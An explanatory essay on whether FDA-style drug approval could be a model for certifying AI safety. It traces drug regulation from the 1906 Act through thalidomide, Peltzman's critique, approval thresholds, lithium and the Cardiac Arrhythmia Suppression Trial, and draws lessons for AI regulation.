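# Drug approval as a model for certifying AI safety

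## How drug approval works and why it is proposed for AI

Drug approval requires a medicine's maker to show a government agency that the medicine is safe and works before it goes on sale. In the United States, that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The system exists because patients cannot judge a drug for themselves, even after taking it. Someone who takes a pill and recovers does not know whether she would have recovered anyway, and someone who falls ill a year later usually cannot tell whether the pill was the cause. Finding out requires comparing many people who took the drug with similar people who did not, so patients rely on those who can make that comparison.

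People who use AI are in a similar position. A programmer can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works, but a chatbot's legal advice reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. A bank that builds a service on an AI model cannot tell from a few weeks of good results how the model will behave in a situation that comes up once in a million uses.

In October, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, wants an FDA-style approval system for AI. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA that the drug is safe, which by Hinton's estimate costs about a billion dollars. He thinks AI companies should face at least that much, according to *An "FDA" for AI: is the idea workable?* (Sky News Arabia). By November he was proposing an international authority to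 which companies would submit evidence on expected benefits and possible harms, according to *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls* (Libnanews). He criticised the commercial race between the large technology companies and said he feared incidents in critical infrastructure. Academics have made versions of the proposal since 2016, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has also likened AI review to the FDA's.

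### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The sponsor is the firm that submits the application, and it runs or commissions nearly all the testing. The FDA's drug centre reviews what the sponsor submits. The agency's *Development & Approval Process* says the centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", although it does some limited research.

Sponsors begin with laboratory and animal tests to find out whether a substance is too dangerous to give to people. According to the FDA, most drugs that enter animal testing never reach human trials, and more than 90 percent of those that clear animal studies do not win approval, often because human trials reveal problems that the animal studies did not. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, as Fierce Biotech reported. A rule that the FDA (2026) issued in September clarifies that sponsors may use human cells or computer models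 where appropriate, but it does not change the standard of evidence.

Before giving the drug to a person, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. It contains the animal data, manufacturing details and the protocol (the written plan) for each proposed trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the agency then has 30 days to let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, but the FDA's control starts years before the drug can be sold. Because sponsors must file these applications, the agency also knows which drugs are under study, so a sponsor would struggle to test one in secret.

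Trials in people then run in three phases. The same FDA guide lists the usual size and length of each phase and the share of drugs that pass it.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Question | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much of the drug can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | About 70% |
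| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | What side effects appear in people with the disease, and how should the large trials run? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug benefit the people it is meant for, and what less common harms does it cause? | 25 to 30% |

Multiply the shares together and six or seven drugs survive out of every hundred that enter Phase 1.

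A single patient's outcome cannot show what would have happened without the drug, so phase 3 compares groups of patients. It usually does this with a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to the drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and even factors that nobody measured. If the groups then fare differently by more than luck would explain, the drug is the likely cause. This reasoning does not require knowing the drug's mechanism, the causal process by which it produces its effects.

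For decades the FDA generally wanted two such trials. By the usual statistical standard, a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that two independent trials both do so is about 0.06 percent. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. They argue that modern biology offers other grounds for confidence, such as measurements showing that a drug has hit its target in the body, and that a second trial does little good if both trials are badly designed. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former officials were unhappy with how the agency developed and announced the policy.

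Prasad and Makary kept an exception under which the FDA may still ask for more trials when a drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific". Knowledge of a drug's mechanism can therefore replace some of the trial evidence. By that logic, an AI model would need extra testing because its workings are obscure and it has many uses.

Once the trials are done, the sponsor submits a new drug application. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review, and then aims to act within ten months, or six for a priority drug. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists reviews the data. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), they consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods are adequate. The FDA says that no drug is absolutely safe,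 and it considers a drug safe if the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. A drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment can therefore be approved with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

An obvious weakness of this system is that the evidence comes from the party that profits from approval. The FDA's main defence is inspection. Its investigators visit trial sites and check the forms sent to the sponsor against medical records and laboratory results. According to an FDA account from about 2007, the agency carried out 300 to 400 of these inspections a year, and about 3 percent led to the most serious classification, which covers offences such as falsifying data. Inspectors also visit factories, because the sponsor has to show that it will sell the same product it tested.

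For difficult cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee's advice is not binding, but the FDA usually follows it. At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining what is wrong. The sponsor can then fix the problems and resubmit the application.

Drug regulation is expensive. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, according to the AI Now Institute, though that also pays for its work on food, medical devices and other areas. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the consumer protection and competition laws that make up most existing US regulation of AI, had $430 million in 2023. Since 1992, drug companies have paid part of the FDA's costs through user fees, which give the agency a financial tie to the firms it judges. In return for the fees, the agency commits to deadlines.

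Regulators approve a drug for a specific use, called its indication or, more generally, its intended use. The label names the disease and the patients for which the sponsor has shown a benefit, and it describes the known risks. The sponsor may not advertise the drug for anything else, but doctors may prescribe it for other conditions.

Then far more people start taking the drug, and new problems appear. If it causes liver failure in one person in 10,000, there is about a three-in-four chance that a large trial would find no cases, even if all 3,000 participants took the drug. Among a million patients, there would be about a hundred cases. The FDA's *Managing Drug Safety Issues* makes the same point about rare harms, but other problems also emerge after approval. Of 222 new therapeutics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32 percent later had what the FDA calls a postmarket safety event: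 a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an official safety communication.

The agency therefore keeps monitoring the drug after approval. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems, and a system called Sentinel searches health records and insurance claims for signs of harm. The FDA can add warnings to the label or take the drug off the market. The sponsor generally needs permission to change the formulation or dosage strength, which it must request through a supplemental application before making the change, according to the FDA's *Step 5*.

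### Approval regulation and its alternatives

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation, meaning that a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may be sold. The law has required proof of effectiveness as well as safety since 1962, but the definition would fit with or without the effectiveness requirement. It does require both the test and the regulator's power to block sales. A firm tests to the regulator's specification because it cannot sell the product without the results. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so a firm that wants approval today will apply again in a few years, which gives it a reason to behave well with the regulator.

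Carpenter and Ezell complain that talk of an FDA for AI has mostly relied on vague metaphors. The vagueness is understandable because several other kinds of regulation resemble approval, and the FDA itself uses some of them alongside its power to refuse approval.

- Conformity assessment is a check that a product meets set standards, often made by its maker or a private body, with no case-by-case government decision. The European Union's AI Act relies on it for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.
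- Mandatory reporting obliges a firm to tell the authorities something and leaves the decision to release with the firm. Article 55 of the same Act makes developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents, as Libnanews explains.
- Auditing puts an outside examiner to work on a firm's records or conduct. Accountants do this with a public company's books every year, and no official decides on the strength of their opinion whether the company may sell its products.
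- Licensing of firms passes judgement on the company. A bank needs a charter before it can open, but it does not run a trial of each new savings account and wait for the results to win approval.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, using a program that adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. They then train it on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks that a computer can mark. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and its developers can read every weight and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

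AI developers, like drug makers, test their products. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block them. These require different tests, because a developer who shows that a model can solve a chemistry problem learns little about how it fails or what a determined person can trick it into doing. The setting also matters, because a model that only writes text can do less damage than the same model working as an agent, with access to a web browser or a company's computers and permission to take many steps on its own. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model in one set of conditions, much as a trial result applies to one dose in one group of patients.

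After testing, the developer releases the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through an app or a connection to their own software, which allows it to change or withdraw the model overnight. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, but then it can't recall them.

Models also change after release far more easily than drugs, which are supposed to stay the same as the version tested in trials. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's thinking about medical products built on generative AI. These products accept open-ended inputs, can give different outputs to similar inputs, and evolve as developers change the underlying model, its standing instructions or its safeguards. A new model may also replace the old one altogether. Alan al-Qareh, an AI analyst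 interviewed by Sky News Arabia, objects to Hinton's proposal for this reason. He argues that a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while an AI model is out of date in six months.

If he is right about the six months, copying the FDA's timetable would not work, because the standard review alone would outlast the model. But most of a drug's ten years is spent on development and on trials that must wait for diseases to run their course, while many tests of an AI model take hours or days. The objection is therefore stronger against the FDA's timetable than against requiring proof before sale.

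Any body that certifies AI would have to decide what evidence the developer must produce, who judges it, and what happens when the product changes or people learn something new about it. The FDA has had to make the same decisions for drugs.

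## Thalidomide and the rule of proof before sale

Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without government approval. The Act banned adulterated drugs and false labels, but to enforce it, officials had to find a product that broke these rules already on sale and then prove their case in court. Selling a dangerous drug was usually legal if its label was accurate.

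In 1937, a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed about a hundred people, many of them children. The firm had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. Officials could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the mixture contained alcohol, and it contained none.

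Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked, before selling it. The company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and the agency could extend that period to at most 180 days. If an official ran out of time, the drug was in effect approved. AI bills that set a review deadline have the same problem.

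### Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, where pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the safety data were insufficient. The 60-day review period did not run while an application was incomplete, so she kept telling the company what was missing, and each new submission started another 60 days.

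Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Richardson-Merrell to show that the drug would not harm a fetus, although she had no evidence that it did. That November, a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. By common estimates, the drug injured about 10,000 children worldwide. Seventeen of them were in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

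The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when news broke of the deformities it caused, although people often say that the agency had already rejected it (Cato Institute, 2024). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees no reason to think that the FDA wouldn't have approved the drug eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter rules of 1962 would not have kept thalidomide out. That is plausible, because thalidomide causes few of these deformities in rats and mice, the animals that laboratories used most.

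Kelsey's delay protected American children because it gave doctors in other countries time to discover the harm. But a delay protects people this way only if another country uses the product first. When a developer releases an AI model worldwide on a single day, no country can learn from another's experience.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company told Kefauver's subcommittee that companies "market so many of their failures". Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide. Thalidomide was an effective sedative with a terrible side effect, but the drug law amendments President Kennedy signed in October 1962 are best known for requiring proof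 that drugs work.

They also removed the time limit on the FDA's review, so a company could not sell a new drug until the agency had explicitly approved it, however long that took.

| Law | What a company needed before selling | What happened if officials did nothing | Who had to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act | Nothing | The drug stayed on sale | Officials had to prove in court that the drug broke the law |
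| 1938 Act | An application with evidence of safety | The company could start selling after 60 days | The company had to supply safety data, and the FDA had to find grounds to object |
| 1962 amendments | FDA approval | The company could not sell | The company had to prove that the drug was safe and effective |

Companies had to prove effectiveness with "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. A drug was effective if it did what its maker claimed, so it did not have to work better than drugs already on sale. Congress also gave the FDA control over trials in people, because Richardson-Merrell had been able to hand out thalidomide samples with little supervision.

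The change in the default matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Under the 1938 Act, a company could sell a drug if the FDA remained unsure about its safety, but after 1962 it could not.

The FDA also had to decide what to do about the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. It asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene expert panels, and the review covered more than 16,000 claims about what these drugs could treat. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending, so about a third of the products with a verdict had failed. Products failed when the evidence for them was inadequate, so a few may have worked, but doctors had kept prescribing them for years.

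### Why people trust an approved drug

The 1962 amendments gave the FDA power over companies, but Congress could not order doctors and patients to trust the agency's decisions. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power* that the agency's power depends on its reputation. By reputation he means what companies, doctors, scientists, politicians and patients believe about its competence and motives. A company that expects the public to side with the FDA is more reluctant to fight it, and Congress is more willing to give new powers to an agency people admire.

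The thalidomide case greatly strengthened the FDA's reputation. Newspapers celebrated Kelsey, and Kennedy gave her an award for distinguished federal service. Carpenter's account also helps explain the FDA's caution, since approving a harmful drug can damage its reputation far more than a slow review can. A new AI agency could have the same legal powers from its first day, but no track record for people to trust.

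Trust also matters to the companies, because buyers may abandon a market in which they can't tell good products from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the drugs for a condition are worth $100 to a patient, half are worthless, and patients can't tell them apart. A sensible patient will pay at most $50. If a good drug costs $60 to supply, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Only worthless drugs remain, and once patients realise this, they stop buying. In a history of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law cites buyers' inability to judge quality as a reason to doubt that market forces would be enough.

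A regulator with the legal power to veto drugs can revive this market only if patients trust it to keep the worthless ones out. If they do, they will pay up to $100, so the good maker can return. If they believe that one approved drug in five is worthless, they will pay only $80. If they believe that half are, they will pay only $50, and the good maker will leave again.

In *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) argue that approval might also help buyers because a veto forces companies to produce information they would not otherwise pay for. They argue that this is useful even if the regulator screens out few bad products. Their working paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), sets out the mathematics.

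In their model, neither the company nor the regulator knows exactly how good a drug is, but the company has a better idea. Suppose, for example, that the company has tried the drug ten times, with either four or three successes. It estimates the drug's quality at 0.4 or 0.3, but the regulator cannot see which. The company can run up to two more tests in public, each of which costs money. It gains from selling the drug whatever its quality, while the regulator will only accept a drug with an estimated quality above, say, 0.41.

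Without a regulator, the company would sell the drug at once, because tests cost money and do not improve it. If a regulator can veto the sale, neither version of the drug is good enough untested. One successful test raises the stronger version to 5 out of 11, or about 0.45, which is enough. The weaker version rises only to 4 out of 11, or about 0.36, so it needs a second success to reach 5 out of 12, or just under 0.42.

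The regulator sees only the new test results. If it thinks most drugs are weak, it will either reject some that have passed one test or require a second test. It will still approve some weak drugs and reject some strong ones, but the public now has test results that the company would never have produced on its own.

Carpenter and colleagues then model the product's users. Each uses one product at a time, learns about it slowly through experience, and switches when it disappoints. People know more about a tested product from the start, so they switch to it sooner when it is better than what they have. They may choose it over an untested rival even if the rival looks slightly better at first.

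This part of the argument depends on switching being difficult or expensive. If you can try a product for free and drop it easily, uncertainty can make it more attractive, because you keep it if it turns out well and lose little if it doesn't. Someone choosing between free chatbots therefore gains less from certification than a hospital that will spend a year installing an AI system.

As evidence, Carpenter and colleagues cite Law's earlier finding that people consumed more of the foods that American states regulated. That fits the theory, although most of those states inspected and tested food without requiring approval of each product. The model also leaves out rare disasters and most of the costs of regulation, and it assumes the test results reach users. The gain in confidence disappears if people think companies are fooling the regulator or colluding with it, a suspicion the FDA later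 faced over the painkiller Vioxx and the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 amendments

Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded that the amendments had hurt the patients they were meant to protect. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical compound each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

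To test whether the 1962 law had caused the fall in new drugs, Peltzman estimated how many would have been introduced without it. He found that before 1962, the number of new drugs had closely followed the size of the drug market, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. Projecting that relationship forward gave about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. He also compared the United States with Britain. In 1960 and 1961, the US had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it had about half as many.

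Fewer new drugs might be a good thing if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling people before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors and patients learned the truth. But new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had on average 8.3 percent of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that the amendments had saved patients very little money on useless drugs.

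He weighed this small saving against the value of the missing drugs, measured by how much more they would have been worth to patients than they cost. He put the net loss at $300 to $400 million a year, plus about $50 million because old drugs faced less competition. Together, these losses were like a 5 to 10 percent tax on all the drugs Americans bought. He thought Congress might as well have imposed "an arbitrary marketing quota" on new drugs.

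The economist Milton Friedman brought these findings to a wide audience in a 1973 *Newsweek* column, according to "Spotlight", a 1976 profile of Peltzman in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Policymakers were less keen, and attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug regulation met an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's online archive.

There is good reason to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but he fitted his equation to only 15 years of data. If the number would not have recovered even without the amendments, they did less damage than he thought. The comparison with Britain still suggests that something went wrong specifically in the US, so I expect the amendments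 account for some of the fall.

Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is weaker. He assumes that doctors and patients can work out a drug's value within four years, but many illnesses improve on their own, so a useless drug can seem to work. The FDA's review later failed about a third of the older products. This doesn't contradict Peltzman directly, because he mostly studied new compounds, while the review also covered combinations of existing drugs, which were far more common. Even among new compounds, he found that experts at the American Medical Association had doubts about the value of 16 of the 80 they assessed from 1960 to 1962, against 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. The share fell by about half, although Peltzman considered the statistical evidence too weak to rely on.

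Carpenter and colleagues object that cost-benefit studies like Peltzman's leave out the value of confidence. If doctors after 1962 could prescribe new drugs with less guesswork, counting the missing drugs overstates the loss. Peltzman also left safety out of his 1973 article and acknowledged that its method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. He argued elsewhere that including such drugs would make the amendments look worse.

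A more recent working paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The covid vaccines are strong evidence that delay can do great harm. But their makers had first tested them in randomised trials with tens of thousands of people, so they are better evidence for faster trials and reviews than for selling drugs without proof.

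### How strict should the threshold be?

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. Delaying a good drug harms patients in the same way as rejecting it, but only until the drug becomes available. For a trial of a given size, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Rejecting every drug would eliminate Type I errors, but patients would get no new drugs.

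The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial, whether the disease is mild or deadly. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) ask what threshold would do the least harm to patients overall. An earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives the details.

They assume that a drug either works or is useless with side effects, and that the odds are even. The expected harm is then:

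Expected harm = ½ × c₁ × (αN + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + γn)

Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug, β is the chance of rejecting one that works, N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. c₁ is the harm per person from side effects, and c₂ is the harm from going without a drug that works. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it exposes more patients to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer for one that may work. The small number γ represents the harm from that wait.

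Montazerhodjat and Lo took their estimates of harm from a national study of death and disability in 2010. They scored each disease and the side effects of medical treatment on a scale where 1 is equivalent to death, giving the side effects 0.07. They then calculated the threshold and trial size that would minimise expected harm.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best threshold (α) | Patients in each half of the trial |
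|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one (0.71 divided by 0.07), so it makes sense to accept a higher chance of approving a useless drug. For prostate cancer, taking a useless drug is the worse mistake. The 2019 article gives similar ranges for the acceptable chance of approving a useless drug, 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this reasoning, the FDA is too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others.

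Whether a drug's risks are acceptable depends on the disease it treats. Thalidomide was too dangerous to use for morning sickness, but the FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

However, the exact percentages assume that half of all tested drugs work. If the FDA adopted a threshold of 28 percent, a company with a useless drug would have more than a one-in-four chance of approval, and more companies would seek approval for drugs that are unlikely to work. If only one in ten tested drugs worked, about seven in ten approved drugs would be useless. Patients would then have good reason to stop trusting approval, and the formula doesn't account for that loss of trust.

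The FDA has moved towards Bayesian methods, which combine new trial results with earlier evidence, but it still uses the conventional error rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls it discouraging that the first approach in the agency's guidance is to calibrate a trial to its Type I error (false positive) rate.

### What each error would cost for AI

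Approving a bad AI model could hurt people who never chose to use it. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, but the criminal has no reason to stop using the model. Similarly, thalidomide worked well as a sedative for the women who took it but injured their children. Peltzman's method of judging products by whether buyers keep buying them would miss this kind of harm.

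The damage could also be widespread, because millions of people can start using the same model within days, and a single flaw would reach all of them. The case for a strict threshold is much stronger when a developer publishes the weights, because it cannot withdraw the model after that.

Rejecting or delaying a good model also does harm. Programmers and researchers go without a better tool, and companies may have to wait for a model that could find security holes before attackers do. How much they lose depends on what they already have. A three-month delay does little harm if last year's model is nearly as good, just as patients lose less from a delayed drug when a similar one is already on sale. But if the new model could speed up the search for a cancer treatment, people might die because of the delay.

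Suppose a three-month review would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits. The review would be worthwhile if it removed a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, but not if it removed only a 0.1 percent chance. Nobody has good estimates of these figures for AI. Montazerhodjat and Lo could look up how many people each disease kills and disables, but there is no comparable record for disasters that AI has not yet caused, so an AI regulator would have to rely heavily on judgement.

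The regulator would also have to decide what the threshold applies to. Even among cancer drugs, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is more than 20 times as lenient as the one for prostate cancer. A general-purpose AI model might draft party invitations for one user and control a chemical plant for another. A single threshold would be too strict for the invitations or too lenient for the plant. The regulator would need to set different requirements for different uses, or hold the whole model to the standard for the most dangerous use that it cannot prevent.

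## Lithium: approving a drug whose mechanism is unknown

In April 1970, the FDA approved lithium carbonate for mania, the phase of bipolar disorder in which people become wildly excited, sleep little and take reckless risks. Nobody knew how lithium calmed them, and scientists still don't. A developer that seeks approval for an AI model it cannot explain would be asking a regulator to make the same kind of decision.

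### A false theory and a useful drug

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, believed that mania came from an excess of some normal body chemical. In the late 1940s he worked in a disused hospital kitchen to find it, according to *The Rise of a Legend*, a history of lithium (Fountoulakis, 2025). He injected patients' urine into guinea pigs and wrongly concluded that urine from manic patients was especially poisonous. He next wanted to test uric acid, which barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The lithium seemed to protect the animals and make them placid, but they were probably showing the first signs of lithium poisoning.

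Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten manic patients, at doses that nineteenth-century doctors had used for illnesses they blamed on uric acid. All ten improved, and five were well enough to go home. The first patient, W.B., had been manic in hospital for five years. He died of lithium poisoning in May 1950. Cade never properly reported the death, and he gave up his research on the drug. He also forbade its use in his hospital, according to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025). Lithium already had a bad reputation because some heart patients had died after cardiologists recommended it as a substitute for table salt.

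Cade's theory was entirely wrong, and a regulator who required a sound explanation would have had to reject lithium even though it worked.

### Blood tests, trials and a single approved use

Two researchers in Melbourne, Edward Trautner and Charles Noack, made lithium much safer without learning anything about how it acts on the brain. They measured the lithium in patients' blood with a flame photometer, an instrument that burns a sample and measures the amount of a metal by the light it gives off. If a patient showed signs of poisoning, the researchers reduced or stopped the dose. In 1951 they reported on 100 patients, none of whom died. More than 30 of the patients had acute mania, and all but one of those improved.

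In Denmark, Mogens Schou ran the first controlled study. He tossed a coin to decide whether a manic patient would start on lithium or a placebo, then swapped the two every fortnight. Only some of his patients went through the full procedure, but the results, published in 1954, supported Cade's findings. When Schou reviewed the world's literature in 1959, he found 15 reports covering 370 patients, 82 percent of whom had improved, but only his own report had a control group.

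Lithium also had no obvious sponsor. Nobody could patent a natural element, so drug companies had little reason to pay for an application. American psychiatrists considered filing one through their own professional college before three companies applied. The FDA approved lithium after 49 other countries had done so.

The approval covered manic episodes only. Many psychiatrists believed that lithium also prevented future episodes. In 1967, Schou and his colleague Poul Baastrup reported that patients had relapsed every 8 months on average before treatment and every 60 to 85 months while taking lithium. But they had compared patients with their own past, and people tend to start a treatment after an unusually bad spell, so many would have had fewer relapses in the following years anyway. Two psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London attacked the claim, and one of them, Aubrey Lewis, called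 lithium treatment "dangerous nonsense". Fountoulakis thinks that the critics were wrong about lithium, but that their objection to the method was probably right.

Baastrup and Schou answered with a double-blind trial that compared patients who stayed on lithium with patients switched to a placebo. The trial was published in August 1970, four months after the FDA's decision on mania, and the agency added prevention to the approved uses in 1974. Doctors could also prescribe lithium for uses the FDA had not approved. The historian Edward Shorter noted in *The history of lithium therapy* (2009) that they widely prescribe it to prevent depression, a use the agency had not accepted.

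Today's label still depends on the blood test. The effective range is 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre of blood, and toxic levels start at 1.5, according to the label text in RegDataLab's *lithium carbonate* profile. A patient at the top of the range is only a fifth below the toxic level, and a few sensitive patients become ill within the range. The boxed warning, reproduced in the drug database DrugCentral, advises doctors to have prompt and accurate blood testing available before they start treatment. Researchers worked out the range by observing patients and did not establish it with certainty until 1976, six years after approval.

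### Seventy years without an explanation

The most influential of the many theories about how lithium works concerned inositol, a molecule that nerve cells recycle and use to pass signals. Lithium blocks an enzyme in that recycling at the concentrations found in patients, so overactive cells might run short of inositol and become less active. Belmaker, whose laboratory worked on the theory for years, describes the evidence against it. Another compound, ebselen, blocks the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, but his group reported in 2020 that it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests.

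A second theory involved an enzyme called GSK-3, but lithium inhibits it only at or above the top of the therapeutic range, where the effect could equally be part of lithium's toxicity. A third involved cyclic AMP, another signalling molecule. If lithium worked through cyclic AMP, chemists should have been able to design a more selective drug that acted on it, but they have not.

Belmaker also notes that researchers in each era found that lithium affected whatever system was then fashionable: first brain chemicals such as norepinephrine, then receptors, then signalling inside the cell, then genes. Lithium may affect all of them, but researchers in each era could find only the effects their instruments could detect.

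Trials established that lithium works, but because its mechanism is unknown, doctors have no laboratory test to predict which patients will respond to it, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Cardiologists in the 1980s had the opposite problem. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, had a convincing mechanism but turned out to kill people. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which the main pumping chambers contract too early. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the beats can set off a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Both drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors assumed they would save lives. By then, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals had been treating extra beats for two decades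 without trial evidence that it helped.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres and planned to enrol 4,400 people. Patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. They first tried the drugs knowing what they were taking. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered, and the drugs had suppressed extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to receive either the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

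The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking one of these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). There was about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

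A careful doctor would have had little warning, because fainting, angina and other non-fatal problems were about as common in both groups, and the patients' heart recordings looked better than before.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes two philosophers' conflicting readings of the case. Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that doctors should trust trials over reasoning from mechanisms, at least when the body is complicated and poorly understood. Bennett Holman replies that many cardiologists had never accepted the reasoning. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment.

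In Holman's account, the companies and the FDA held a conference to decide what the drugs had to achieve in trials. The chairman had industry support, and most speakers favoured counting extra heartbeats. The FDA accepted this count as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, though some of its staff acknowledged that fewer extra beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients.

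Both readings can be right. The theory had a gap, and the companies had good financial reasons not to look for it, since a trial that measures deaths takes far more patients and time. AI developers face a similar temptation, because counting how many harmful requests a model refuses in a test is much easier than finding out whether the refusals prevent any harm.

### Why random assignment can establish a cause

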